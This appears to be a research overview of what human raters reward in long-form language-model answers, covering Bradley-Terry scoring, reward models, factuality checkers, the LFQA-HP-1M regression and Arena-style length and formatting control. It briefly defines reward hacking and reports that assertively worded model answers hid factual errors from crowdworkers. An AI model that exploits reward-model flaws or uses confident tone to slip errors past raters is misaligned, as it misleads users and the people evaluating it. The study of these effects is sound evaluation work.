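# Which qualities of long-form text human raters reward beyond factual accuracy

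## What is being measured when people prefer one long text to another?

In human preference evaluation, people compare outputs from language models (programs that write text in reply to a prompt) and record which they like better. Developers use the results to rank models and to train them to write the kind of answer people choose. When people compare long-form answers, which run from several sentences to several thousand words, factual accuracy affects their choice, but so may the order of the material, how much of the question the answer covers, its length, its layout and its prose. A vote records only which answer the person preferred, so it does not separate the effects of these qualities.

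Take the question of why leaves change colour in autumn, and this answer:

> Leaves look green because they are full of chlorophyll, the pigment that captures light. As the days shorten, the tree stops replacing the chlorophyll that breaks down. Yellow pigments, which were there all summer, then show through. Some trees, such as maples, also make a red pigment in autumn.

Here are the same four sentences in another order:

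> Some trees, such as maples, also make a red pigment in autumn. Yellow pigments, which were there all summer, then show through. Leaves look green because they are full of chlorophyll, the pigment that captures light. As the days shorten, the tree stops replacing the chlorophyll that breaks down.

The two answers contain the same facts in the same number of words, and a fact-checker would pass both. But anyone reading the jumbled version has to work out what the yellow pigments are showing through, and the text ends where the explanation should begin. Probably few people would choose it.

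### The qualities and where they run together

Researchers have no settled vocabulary for the differences between those two answers. Belz, Mille and Thomson (2025), in *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions*, tried to build one from what evaluators already do. They started from a survey of 165 papers that used more than 200 names for qualities of text. About two thirds of those names marked no real difference. Papers also use the same name for different qualities. Of three papers that reported "fluency", one barely defined it, one meant grammar, and one meant grammar plus logic.

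*Coherence* is how well a text's sentences and sections follow from one another and form one whole. Belz and colleagues say it requires both good order and good linkage (connectives, pronouns, repeated terms), and that neither is sufficient alone. The jumbled leaf answer lacks both, because the yellow appears before the green has gone, and "also" and "then" don't refer to anything earlier.

*Completeness* is how much of the question a response answers, and *relevance* is how directly it addresses the question. Adding a sentence about maple syrup to the leaf answer would reduce only its relevance, while cutting the sentence about red pigment would reduce only its completeness.

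*Readability* is how easily a reader can take in the text. Formulas such as Flesch Reading Ease estimate it from the length of words and sentences, so they would give both leaf answers the same score and miss the differences between them. Belz and colleagues point out that a string of very short, repetitive sentences does well on this kind of readability but badly on fluency, meaning how smoothly the text flows.

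*Formatting* is visible layout, including headings, lists, bold type and emojis. It is separate from the order of the ideas, although a numbered list can make a badly ordered answer look organised. *Prose style* covers most of the rest, such as word choice, formality, rhythm and the amount of jargon. Which style is better depends on the context. A legal notice should be more formal than a message to a friend, and Belz and colleagues accordingly class formality, along with output length, as a feature that can be right at either end of the scale.

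In practice, some studies combine these qualities in a single measure. The readability criterion in *FRABench and UFEval* (2025), a project on fine-grained automatic evaluation, includes fluency, clarity of ideas and logic, so it overlaps with coherence. Human evaluators in *Statistical Multicriteria Evaluation of LLM-Generated Text* (2025) gave a mark for "quality" based on how human-like, fluent and coherent a text seemed, so a low mark could mean a failure on any of the three.

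The qualities are also correlated in the texts themselves. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) observe in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that a complete answer usually needs some elaboration, so answers that are both complete and succinct are rare. Raters also confuse the qualities. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, cite interview research in which unclear definitions led human annotators to conflate fluency with grammar. In their own test, an LLM judge (a language model that scores text in place of a person) confused qualities more than human experts did. When GPT-3.5 marked summaries for fluency, coherence, relevance and consistency, most of its four sets of marks correlated with one another far more strongly than the experts' marks did.

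### From choices to scores

Evaluators collect judgments in two main ways. On a rating scale, a person gives each response a number. In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one.

On Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, a visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them, "tie" or "both are bad". Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024, *Chatbot Arena*) chose to compare answers in pairs because they saw no way to hold a large crowd to a consistent grading standard. Two people might score the same answer 70 and 90, but both can say which of two answers they prefer. By January 2024 the site had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users.

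Rating scales can still work if the analysis compares each person's ratings only with their own other ratings. In PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, up to four models answered each participant's opening prompt, and the participant rated every answer from 1 to 100. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 of these ratings in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*. They looked only at differences within a conversation, which removes the effect of any participant's general tendency to rate generously. Ratings still varied widely, with a median gap of 52 points between a participant's highest- and lowest-rated answers.

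Comparing two texts side by side can also exaggerate small differences in tone or style, according to *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), a study of LLM judges. The same could plausibly happen with human raters, but this evidence comes from models.

To turn choices into scores, researchers generally use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each option one number and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their numbers, *a* and *b*:

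P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

Equal scores give 0.5. If the orderly leaf answer scores 2 and the jumbled one scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 0.73, so about 73 raters in 100 should choose the orderly version. A gap of 2 would raise that to 88. We can also use the formula to calculate the gap from raters' choices. In the Chatbot Arena data, voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo to the much smaller Mistral 7B in 90% of 144 contests, which corresponds to a gap of about 2.2.

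Giving each text a single score is a strong assumption, and people's preferences violate it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, lists two ways this happens. Preferences can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, when a different quality decides each comparison. Raters can also disagree with each other. If half of them prefer a brief answer and half prefer a full one, the model will give the two answers equal scores, even though no rater considers them equal, and pairwise votes alone cannot reveal the two groups.

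### Training on the scores

Chatbot Arena scores whole models, but training needs a score for any text, including texts that nobody has rated. A reward model provides these scores. It is typically a language model with an added output layer that produces a single number for a prompt and response. Each training example contains a prompt, the response that won and the response that lost. The training procedure uses the Bradley–Terry formula and the reward model's current scores to compute a penalty for each example, −log P(winner preferred). If the reward model scores the orderly leaf answer 1 point higher than the jumbled one, the penalty is 0.31. If it scores the jumbled one 1 point higher, the penalty is 1.31. The procedure then adjusts the reward model's parameters to reduce the total penalty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes this as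 logistic regression on reward differences.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no absolute meaning. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a given prompt leaves the formula's results unchanged, and a reward of 3.2 does not by itself show that an answer is good.

The next step is reinforcement learning. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. This repeats over many prompts without a human reading the answers, so the policy can learn to exploit any mistake in the reward model. Raising the reward without improving what it was supposed to measure is called reward hacking.

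Mistakes are likely because, as *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) explains, the training objective includes which answer won but not which quality decided it. When two qualities usually occur together, the reward model has little evidence of which one mattered.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured how correlation between two qualities affects what reward models learn. They used a dataset that scores each response for truthfulness and instruction-following, and generated artificial preferences that gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. The reward models had to infer these weights from the preferences. As the correlation between the two qualities in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs like those in training fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On pairs where the two qualities favored different responses,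 it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%, where guessing would score 50%. Testing only on pairs like those in training would therefore have missed most of the loss. The correlation in the unaltered dataset was 0.63.

### Counting correct facts

Programs can measure factual accuracy without asking anyone which text they prefer. A program breaks the response into claims that it can check one at a time, looks for evidence on each, often through a web search, and labels each claim as supported or not. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) defines factual precision as *S/T* and the detail level as *S*, where *T* is the number of claims and *S* is the number with support. A response with ten claims, eight of them supported, has a precision of 0.8 and a detail level of 8.

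Evaluators need both numbers, because a response can reach perfect precision by making only one safe claim. A common way to combine them is to set a target number of claims *K*, calculate recall as *S/K*, capped at 1, and take the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With *K* at 20, the ten-claim response has a recall of 0.4 and a combined score of 0.53.

Three common tools for checking factual accuracy differ mainly in how they extract claims. FActScore, the oldest, was built around biographies. SAFE extends the idea to other topics, rewrites vague references so that each claim stands alone, and drops claims it rates as irrelevant. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims and uses the neighbouring sentences as context.

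To check VeriScore's labels, Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims by hand, and VeriScore matched their consensus on 84%. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, so many "unsupported" claims are true statements for which the search found nothing. Changing the evidence matters even more. When the researchers checked biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead of web results, precision dropped by about twenty points for the methods that wrote long answers.

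This calculation does not measure coherence. The two leaf answers yield the same claims, so they should get the same marks, apart from some noise in the extraction. Precision and detail level do not measure relevance either, since a true claim that does not help to answer the question counts as much as one that does. Training rewards can use these same counts, in which case they also fail to measure coherence and relevance.

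### Finding out which quality decided the vote

There are three ways to learn why a rater picks one long answer over another: ask the rater, look for patterns across many votes, or change one thing in the text and see whether the vote changes.

People's stated reasons for preferring a text are decent evidence of what they noticed or felt, but they cannot show what in the text produced the feeling. A reader may sincerely report that an answer was "informative" when the impression came from its length. After each PRISM conversation, participants rated how much each of seven attributes, such as factuality or helpfulness, had mattered in choosing their favourite response. Chen and colleagues found that these ratings were strongly associated with how well participants thought the response had done on the same attribute (0.55 in standardised units), but hardly at all with a measurable text feature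 meant to match the attribute (0.01). Some of that gap reflects crude measurement, because most of the text features were poor stand-ins for what people perceived. But it also fits a long line of psychological research that Chen and colleagues review, including an experiment in which people explained choices they had not made.

Regression can show which qualities of a text predict people's choices, and it can use the enormous number of votes that already exist. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) scored pairs of long answers on nine qualities, mostly with automatic tools, and fitted a model that predicts the human choice from the differences in scores. Each quality's weight describes how the odds of winning change with that quality when the other eight stay the same. The weights don't necessarily show what causes people to choose an answer. Relevance had a negative weight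 in this model, which is unlikely to mean that people want irrelevant answers. The relevance score probably picked up something else, and the authors suspect it was verbosity.

Adding length and formatting as terms in a statistical model of preferences controls for those two factors, but not for anything the analyst did not measure, including some characteristics of the raters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts, who ask specialised questions, receive answers full of jargon and happen to like jargon. Pooling their votes with everyone else's makes jargon look like a quality that raters reward, though a layperson might hate the same answer.

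Changing the text deals with both problems. A causal claim concerns what the same person would have chosen had the text differed in only one respect. Ordinary data don't include that alternative text, so the experimenter writes it. The leaf answers are a small example, and Hu and colleagues also swap sentences as one of their 18 kinds of targeted damage. If the two versions have the same facts, length and layout, and are randomly placed left and right, only the order of the sentences can explain a lopsided vote. Regression could in principle support the same conclusion, but only if no hidden factor shaped both the texts people saw and the texts they liked, and if the data included every combination of qualities. There is little reason to expect either condition to hold in preference data from users who write their own prompts.

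It is hard to change only one feature of a text. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate a single feature, such as length, list structure or jargon. Any rewriting also makes unintended changes, so they had the model rewrite the result to undo the exaggeration and compared the two rewritten versions, which both contain such changes. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the majority decided.

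Even so, their own example of added length shows that an edit meant to change only length can also change content. The short answer says that exercise helps the heart, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The long one adds jogging, a thirty-minute daily minimum and the hormone cortisol, so a reader who prefers it may be rewarding detail rather than wordiness. With a hundred pairs, any win rate near one half also has a margin of error of roughly ten percentage points, which is enough to hide a modest effect. The result may not apply to other kinds of writing either, since, as Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note, the ideal conciseness differs between a summary and a story.

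## Which qualities predict the long answer that people choose?

LFQA-HP-1M, the dataset behind the puzzling negative weight on relevance, contains 1.3 million comparisons of long answers, making it one of the largest public collections of its kind. In this dataset, coherence and completeness predict people's choices far better than factual accuracy does. Taken at face value, this suggests that people would usually prefer a well-organised answer with unreliable facts to a jumbled one with reliable facts. How far to trust this result depends on where the votes came from and how a program scored qualities such as coherence.

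### Where the votes came from

Jahan and colleagues merged three existing public datasets: about 33,000 conversations from Chatbot Arena, about 17,000 long-form questions with human choices from LFQA-Eval, and SHP-2, which has 4.8 million answers from Reddit and Stack Exchange. Users of those two sites vote individual answers up or down and don't have to compare two side by side. In SHP-2, a later answer counts as preferred if it has a higher score than an earlier one, because it had less time to collect votes.

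Many of the prompts did not call for a long explanation, so the researchers kept only long-form questions. With the help of five annotators, they defined these as questions that express a single need for information and take several sentences of explanation or reasoning to answer. The definition excludes requests for personal advice, recommendations, code or creative writing. The researchers used Llama-4, a language model, to classify about 900,000 prompts, and kept the roughly 300,000 that it labelled long-form with full confidence. On a hand-labelled sample, about 92% of the questions Llama-4 accepted were long-form, but it missed four in ten of the long-form questions. The results therefore concern explanatory answers and may not carry over to stories or research reports.

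For the regression, Jahan and colleagues drew 5,074 pairs: 750 each from Chatbot Arena and LFQA-Eval, about 2,040 from Reddit and 1,536 from Stack Exchange. Forum votes therefore make up about 70% of the choices, and people, not language models, wrote the answers in those pairs. The votes also predate the 2026 dataset, since all three sources date from 2023 or earlier.

### Nine scores and their weights

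The regression on the nine scores has this form:

P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*₁*d*₁ + *w*₂*d*₂ + … + *w*₉*d*₉)))

Here each *d* is A's score on one quality minus B's, and each *w* is that quality's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the gap between the two answers calculated as a weighted sum of their differences on the nine qualities. If A leads by one point on a single quality and the other eight are equal, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−*w*)). The last column of the table gives the result.

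| Quality | Source of the score | Weight | Chance of winning with a one-point lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Language model with a scoring prompt | 0.59 | 64% |
| Completeness | Language model with a scoring prompt | 0.41 | 60% |
| Conciseness | Formula based on the density of content words | 0.17 | 54% |
| Use of examples | Llama-4, present or absent | 0.12 | 53% |
| Fluency | Language model with a scoring prompt | 0.09 | 52% |
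| Factuality | VeriScore, on a smaller model than GPT-4o | 0.05 | 51% |
| Specificity | Classifier developed for company earnings calls | 0.04 | 51% |
| Grammar | LanguageTool, a grammar checker | −0.04 | 49% |
| Relevance | Language model with a scoring prompt | −0.31 | 42% |

These percentages depend on how much of each scale one point covers. Jahan and colleagues rescaled any continuous scores that did not already run from 1 to 5, including factuality and conciseness, which originally ran from 0 to 1. If the regression used the rescaled scores without further changes, one point is a quarter of the range for every quality except the use of examples, where it is the whole range. Going from the bottom of the factuality scale to the top, with everything else equal, would then raise an answer's chances of being chosen only from 50% to 55%, while doing the same for coherence would raise them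 to 91%.

However, a one-point lead may be common for one quality and rare for another. The rescaling assigns 1 to the lowest score in the data and 5 to the highest, so a few extreme answers can compress all the others into a narrow range. Lexical density, the basis of the conciseness score, seems especially prone to this. Weights per typical difference would be easier to compare, but Jahan and colleagues report only weights per point, without standard errors. A rough calculation for the approximately 3,550 training pairs gives a standard error of about 0.04 for a quality on which paired answers typically differ by a point, and a larger one for qualities that overlap. By that standard, the weights on factuality, specificity and grammar could easily be zero, but not those on coherence and completeness.

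Using all nine scores, the regression picks the answer people preferred in 68% of pairs it has not seen, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, which reads both answers in full, reaches 69%, or 70% when its prompt includes definitions of the nine qualities. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama-4 Scout, both from 2025, reach 68%. Differences this small are within sampling error. The regression does well for such a simple formula, but it still gets nearly a third of the choices wrong. Some of those errors are probably due to noise in the votes that no judge could predict.

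### What the coherence and relevance scores contain

The coherence prompt says that an answer should build up sentence by sentence and not be a heap of related information. But its scoring steps also have the model check whether the answer covers the key points of the question. Cutting the sentence about red pigment from the leaf answer would therefore lower both its coherence and completeness scores, even though the remaining text would still be orderly. Hu and colleagues found that a language model's scores for different qualities tend to move together, which is another reason to doubt that these two scores are separate. The evidence that people choose answers that are both complete and coherent is stronger than the evidence for either quality alone. Even the combined result is only a correlation, because nobody reordered an answer and took a new vote.

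The result for relevance is harder to explain. Its weight of −0.31 means that people choose the more relevant of two otherwise equal answers only 42% of the time. Jahan and colleagues suggest that relevance may barely differ between paired answers. That would make the weight uncertain, but would not explain why it is large and negative. They also suggest that verbose answers get higher relevance scores, but this seems inconsistent with their scoring prompt, which includes instructions to penalise redundant and excess information.

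A more likely explanation is that the scores overlap. The relevance score is based on a prompt about how well an answer covers the main points and how much surplus it contains. Coverage is already in the completeness and coherence scores. Once the regression holds those two scores constant, most of what remains in the relevance score is the absence of surplus, so its negative weight means that voters don't mind some surplus, or even like it. On a forum, that could be an anecdote or a useful tip that nobody asked for. The positive weight on conciseness doesn't contradict this, since a long digression can be as dense in content words as a short answer.

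The overlap also means that relevant answers may win more often than irrelevant ones, even though relevance has a negative weight. If an answer leads by one point each on relevance, coherence and completeness, as one written with a good understanding of the question probably would, the three weights add up to 0.69 and its chance of winning is 67%. The 42% applies only in the unusual case where an answer is more relevant but no more complete or coherent. In the PRISM ratings, where Chen and colleagues used a different automatic measure of relevance, relevance had a clearly positive weight (3.69, against 1.58 for coherence).

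### How much a forum vote says about quality

SHP scores come from Reddit votes, and *Human or Synthetic?* (2026), which compares sources of training data, lists visibility, humour and community norms among the things they reflect besides helpfulness. Models trained on SHP did worse than the untrained baseline in every model family in the experiment, and restricting the data by topic or score did not close the gap with better sources. This was partly because forum comments don't sound like an assistant's answers, so the experiment did not test the votes alone. The results are still a reason to doubt a dataset that takes most of its labels from the same kind of vote.

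Stack Exchange has its own distortions. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) notes that voters on Stack Overflow, its programming site, see answers sorted by votes, with the asker's accepted answer marked. An early lead can therefore sustain itself. Longer replies on Stack Exchange also tend to get more upvotes, which *WorldPM* (2025), a project on training preference models with forum data, attributes to the greater effort put into them. Length is not among the nine scores, so the weights of qualities that correlate with it, especially completeness, may reflect some of its influence.

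The timing rule in SHP-2 removes the advantage of being first, but it may introduce another distortion. In every pair that satisfies the rule, the preferred answer was posted later, so its writer could read the earlier answer and fill in whatever was missing. That alone would make completeness look important. Separate regressions for forum votes and Chatbot Arena votes would show whether the two groups have the same tastes, but the published weights pool all the sources.

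### Where LLM judges disagreed with people

When language models judged the same dataset, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice on 419 test pairs. In 248 of these (59%), it picked the longer answer and people picked the shorter. Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the longer answer in 248 of its 432 disagreements (57%). Splits as uneven as these two would rarely occur by chance. Llama-4 Scout picked the longer answer in 232 of 431 (54%), which is close enough to even that chance could explain it. Jahan and colleagues call GPT-4o and Gemini "long-biased". The label seems fair, though the bias looks mild, since people chose the longer answer in about four of every ten disagreements with these two models.

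The judges were unreliable in other ways too. Swapping the order of the two answers lowered the accuracy of Gemini and Llama-4 by about two percentage points and left GPT-4o's almost unchanged. When the judges compared three answers to the same question, their choices were sometimes circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A). This happened in 15.3% of the cases that could reveal a circle for Gemini, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 4.7% for GPT-4o.

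Finally, the researchers altered the answers with two programs that look for changes likely to fool a smaller classifier. Replacing words with synonyms lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 3% in relative terms, and garbling letters within words lowered it by about 11%. The test with garbled letters is slightly unfair because people had voted on the clean text, and they might also have turned against an answer full of typos.

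### Why factual accuracy has so little weight

Measurement error must explain some of the gap. Random noise in a score shrinks its weight towards zero, and Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore wrongly rejects many true claims. The difference between two noisy scores is noisier still. But noise would have to be extreme to explain the whole gap. Even if it had shrunk the factuality weight to a third of its proper size, the corrected figure would be 0.16, and a one-point lead would still win only 54% of the time. The completeness scores probably also reflect some of the effect of factuality, since the completeness prompt asks whether an answer "accurately captures the main points". An inaccurate answer could therefore lose marks for completeness as well as on VeriScore.

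Alternatively, the errors may be real and the voters may not notice them. Earlier evidence for this comes from *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023). Crowdworkers looked for ten types of error in 900 texts, mostly model-written summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, while other crowdworkers rated the same texts from 1 to 5 on whatever they thought important. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall rating most. Factual errors, and misstatements of what the prompt had said, lowered it much less. The study didn't use an automatic fact-checker, so noise from one can't explain why factual errors had so little effect.

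The crowdworkers were poor fact-checkers themselves, even though their instructions told them to use Google or Wikipedia. In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or with great authority. They then checked a subset of 300 outputs carefully themselves, as a stand-in for experts. Leaving refusals aside, these were the shares of answers marked as containing a factual error:

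| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Answer cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Answer assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported factual errors three times as often in the cautious answers as in the assertive ones, but the researchers found errors half as often in the cautious answers. The 300 outputs were split among five sets of instructions, so each figure in the last column could be off by about ten points. There is much better evidence that an assertive tone makes errors harder for crowdworkers to spot than that it makes a model less accurate. The second conclusion would be rash, partly because the cautious answers were also shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

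Assertiveness was strongly correlated with overall ratings (0.68), but Hosking and colleagues say they can't tell whether it raised the ratings, since good answers may simply sound more confident. Disliking an answer also seems to have led people to find more wrong with it. In an attention check, people saw an answer that the same model had written for a different prompt. They marked it down for factual errors as well as for irrelevance, although the instructions asked them to judge the two separately.

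In *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024), Li, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo score both answers in about 5,200 pairs from Chatbot Arena on 29 properties, including the number of minor, moderate and severe errors. The errors could be wrong facts, contradictions, or mistakes in mathematics or code. The researchers then used a regression for each kind of task to estimate how often an answer would win if it did better on one property and equally well on the rest. Averaged over the tasks, an answer with fewer severe errors had a 63% chance of winning with human raters. Having fewer moderate errors gave a 52% chance, and having fewer minor errors gave 49%, which is no advantage. For GPT-4-Turbo's own choices, the figures were 76%, 58% and 50%.

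People's indifference to small mistakes is consistent with the low factuality weight in LFQA-HP-1M. VeriScore counts a wrong date mentioned in passing and a wrong answer to the question as one unsupported claim each, so it will predict votes badly if voters care only about the wrong answer. On knowledge questions, the category closest to those in LFQA-HP-1M, the absence of severe errors had the strongest effect on human votes of all 29 properties, ahead of length and relevance. Relevance counted there only when one answer was completely off topic. This avoids the overlap with completeness and may be why relevance had a positive effect. Li and colleagues also found that people dislike answers that admit the model's limits, so an honest "I can't verify this" may lose votes.

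These regressions reproduce about 78% of the human choices, compared with 68% for LFQA-HP-1M, but the figures are only loosely comparable because Li and colleagues removed ties and used no forum votes. They also coded each property only as better, equal or worse, so an answer with one fewer severe error counted the same as an answer with five fewer. GPT-4-Turbo marked the errors, and when four of the researchers checked a sample, they agreed with 85% of the errors it had listed.

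In the 2026 regression, as in both older studies, ordinary factual errors lost an answer few votes. Another dataset from 2026 suggests that voters do still care about accuracy. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) analysed blind comparisons of medical answers in which the clinician who voted also marked both answers for accuracy, harmlessness and other qualities. Across 5,168 comparisons, accuracy and harmlessness together predicted the vote almost as well as length, clarity and completeness did, with a fit of 0.55 compared with 0.59 (0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect). Clinicians chose the answer they had marked as less accurate in only 2.1% of votes.

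Elhassan and colleagues emphasise that "surface" features explain slightly more than safety does. But the gap is only 0.04, and it is odd to call completeness a surface feature in medicine, where an answer that leaves out a warning sign can do harm. All the features together reach 0.73, so what the two groups explain must overlap by about 0.41. This means the answers that clinicians found clear and complete were mostly the ones they also found accurate. In another 37% of votes, they had marked the two answers as equally accurate, so they must have chosen on some other basis.

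The same clinician gave both the marks and the vote. A clinician who already liked an answer may have marked it up on everything, which would inflate both measures of fit. Hosking's crowdworkers similarly marked a misplaced answer down on everything. The marks also record how accurate an answer seemed to one clinician, which may differ from how accurate it was. But perceived accuracy is what matters for predicting a vote, and VeriScore does not measure it.

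## How much do length and formatting change people's votes?

The regression on LFQA-HP-1M left out length and formatting, so it can't show how much either affects votes. The best-known estimates come from Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked near the top of the site, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than users' anecdotes suggested they should. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, which then ran the site, used a method called style control to test whether the length and formatting of the answers could explain these rankings.

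### How style control works

Style control extends the Bradley–Terry formula. To the gap between model A's score, *a*, and model B's, *b*, it adds one term each for length, headings, lists and bold type:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b* + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄)))

Each *z* measures how much more of one feature A has than B, and each coefficient γ measures how strongly that feature is associated with winning. Length is counted in tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process.

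LMSYS measures each lead as a proportion, (A − B) / (A + B), so a gap of 20 tokens counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). It then standardises these proportions, so that one unit is one standard deviation across all the contests. If the standard deviation for length were 0.3, for example, a one-unit lead would be 650 tokens against 350.

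One regression estimates the models' scores and the coefficients for length and formatting. It can separate them because the same models are compared many times, and the gap in length between their answers varies. If model A beats model B more often when A's answer is longer, that raises the length coefficient rather than A's score. Arena then ranks the models by their scores alone, which amounts to predicting how they would do if their answers had the same length and formatting.

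### What the coefficients are worth

In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (April 2025), Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emoji count and the tone of the answers to the analysis. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, sorted the tone of each chatbot's replies into five categories. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for two models with equal scores.

| Feature | 2024 coefficient | 2025 coefficient | Chance of winning with a one-unit lead (2025) |
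|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.2381 | 55.9% |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.0290 | 50.7% |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.0201 | 50.5% |
| Bold type | 0.019 | 0.0135 | 50.3% |
| Emojis | – | −0.0039 | 49.9% |
| Very positive tone | – | 0.0285 | 50.7% |
| Positive tone | – | 0.0146 | 50.4% |
| Neutral tone | – | −0.0258 | 49.4% |
| Negative tone | – | −0.0428 | 48.9% |
| Very negative tone | – | −0.0034 | 49.9% |

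If two answers are otherwise equal and one has a one-unit lead in length, about 56% of voters should choose the longer one, since 1 / (1 + exp(−0.2381)) = 1 / 1.788 ≈ 0.56. That effect is small on any single vote, but it matters for rankings. It is worth about 41 points on Arena's rating scale, and only 26 points separated first place from tenth on the text leaderboard that Arena (2026) published on 22 November.

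The formatting coefficients are much smaller than the one for length, partly because long answers also tend to have more formatting. When LMSYS left length out of the 2024 regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Most of the apparent appeal of lists therefore overlaps with that of length, and we can't tell for certain from the regression which one voters were responding to.

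Tone looks much more important in the raw votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but this percentage isn't adjusted for answer length or which model wrote the answer, so it could be high because the most cheerful models win for other reasons. Very negative answers also beat mildly negative ones 65% of the time, probably because some users ask a chatbot to insult them and prefer the harsher answer.

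The 2024 adjustment for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from sixth place to eleventh and Grok-2-mini from sixth to eighteenth. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from sixth to fourth and Claude 3 Opus from sixteenth to tenth. Formatting affected some of these moves more than you would expect from its small coefficients. Adjusting for length alone raised Claude 3 Opus only to fourteenth, while adjusting for formatting alone raised it to eighth. In 2025, adjustment lowered Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the rankings and raised Claude 3.7.

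Arena's leaderboard has applied style control by default since May 2025 (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *RSI Arena*), though Arena also publishes the unadjusted rankings. For models that search the web, Arena made the unadjusted ranking the default in August 2025 because style had different effects there, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). On 22 November 2026, the text leaderboard covered 427 models and 9.24 million votes, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a score of 1,527.

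### Do other voters respond in the same way?

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar analysis of votes from a different setting. Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI, runs a chat application for registered users. The application occasionally shows a user two answers, one from the model they were already talking to and one from another model. The users have a median age of 31, nearly nine in ten have been to college, and most take part in three or fewer comparisons. Everyday questions and small talk are common, and only about 12% of prompts involve coding.

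When one answer was 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 English words) longer than the other, it won 67% of the time and lost 20%, and the rest were ties. These percentages aren't adjusted for model quality, so longer answers may have won partly because better models wrote them.

Scale AI's version of style control adjusts for length, the number of formatting elements and loading time. It moved Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most verbose models, from first place to fourth and Gemini 2.5 Flash from fifth to eighth, while GPT-5 Chat rose from second to first. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which often returned plain text, gained points from the formatting adjustment.

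Slower answers also tended to win. Scale AI suspects that users take a delay as a sign of careful thought. Adjusting for loading time therefore lowers the rank of models that reason before they answer, even though reasoning helped on the harder prompts.

In standings from after April 2026, Scale Labs, the company's research arm, ranks Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 Chat and two versions of Claude Opus 4.7 as tied for first. Its *SEAL Showdown Methodology* page gives no newer estimates of style effects, but two other 2026 projects do.

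Huang and colleagues had ten AI agents each train a chatbot from the same base model, in two rounds, and had people compare the chatbots after each round. They used Arena's method, so their coefficients are on the same scale as Arena's. The coefficient for length was 0.17 in the first round, below Arena's value, and 0.39 in the second, above it. The coefficient for bold type fell from 0.22 to about zero. The rounds had only 795 and 1,096 votes, so these changes may be mostly noise. The coefficients for lists were 0.29 and 0.22, and both 95% intervals are entirely above Arena's 2024 estimate, so these voters probably did like lists more than Arena's voters had.

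In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes, far more than a length coefficient of 0.17 would suggest. Highly rated chatbots also tended to write longer answers, and the regression attributes much of their success to the chatbots themselves rather than to length.

The larger re-estimate comes from Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 127,000 French-language votes on 116 models. Its measures included vocabulary variety, calculated as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words. If two answers were otherwise equal, the one that was one standard deviation ahead in vocabulary variety would win 54% of votes. The same lead would win 53% for bold type and 52% for length. Readability formulas added little. The length figure isn't directly comparable with Arena's 56%,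 because the French study standardised the difference in tokens, while Arena standardised the proportional difference.

The adjustment can change a ranking drastically. On Compar:IA's live leaderboard in July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

### Is length a shortcut or part of the quality?

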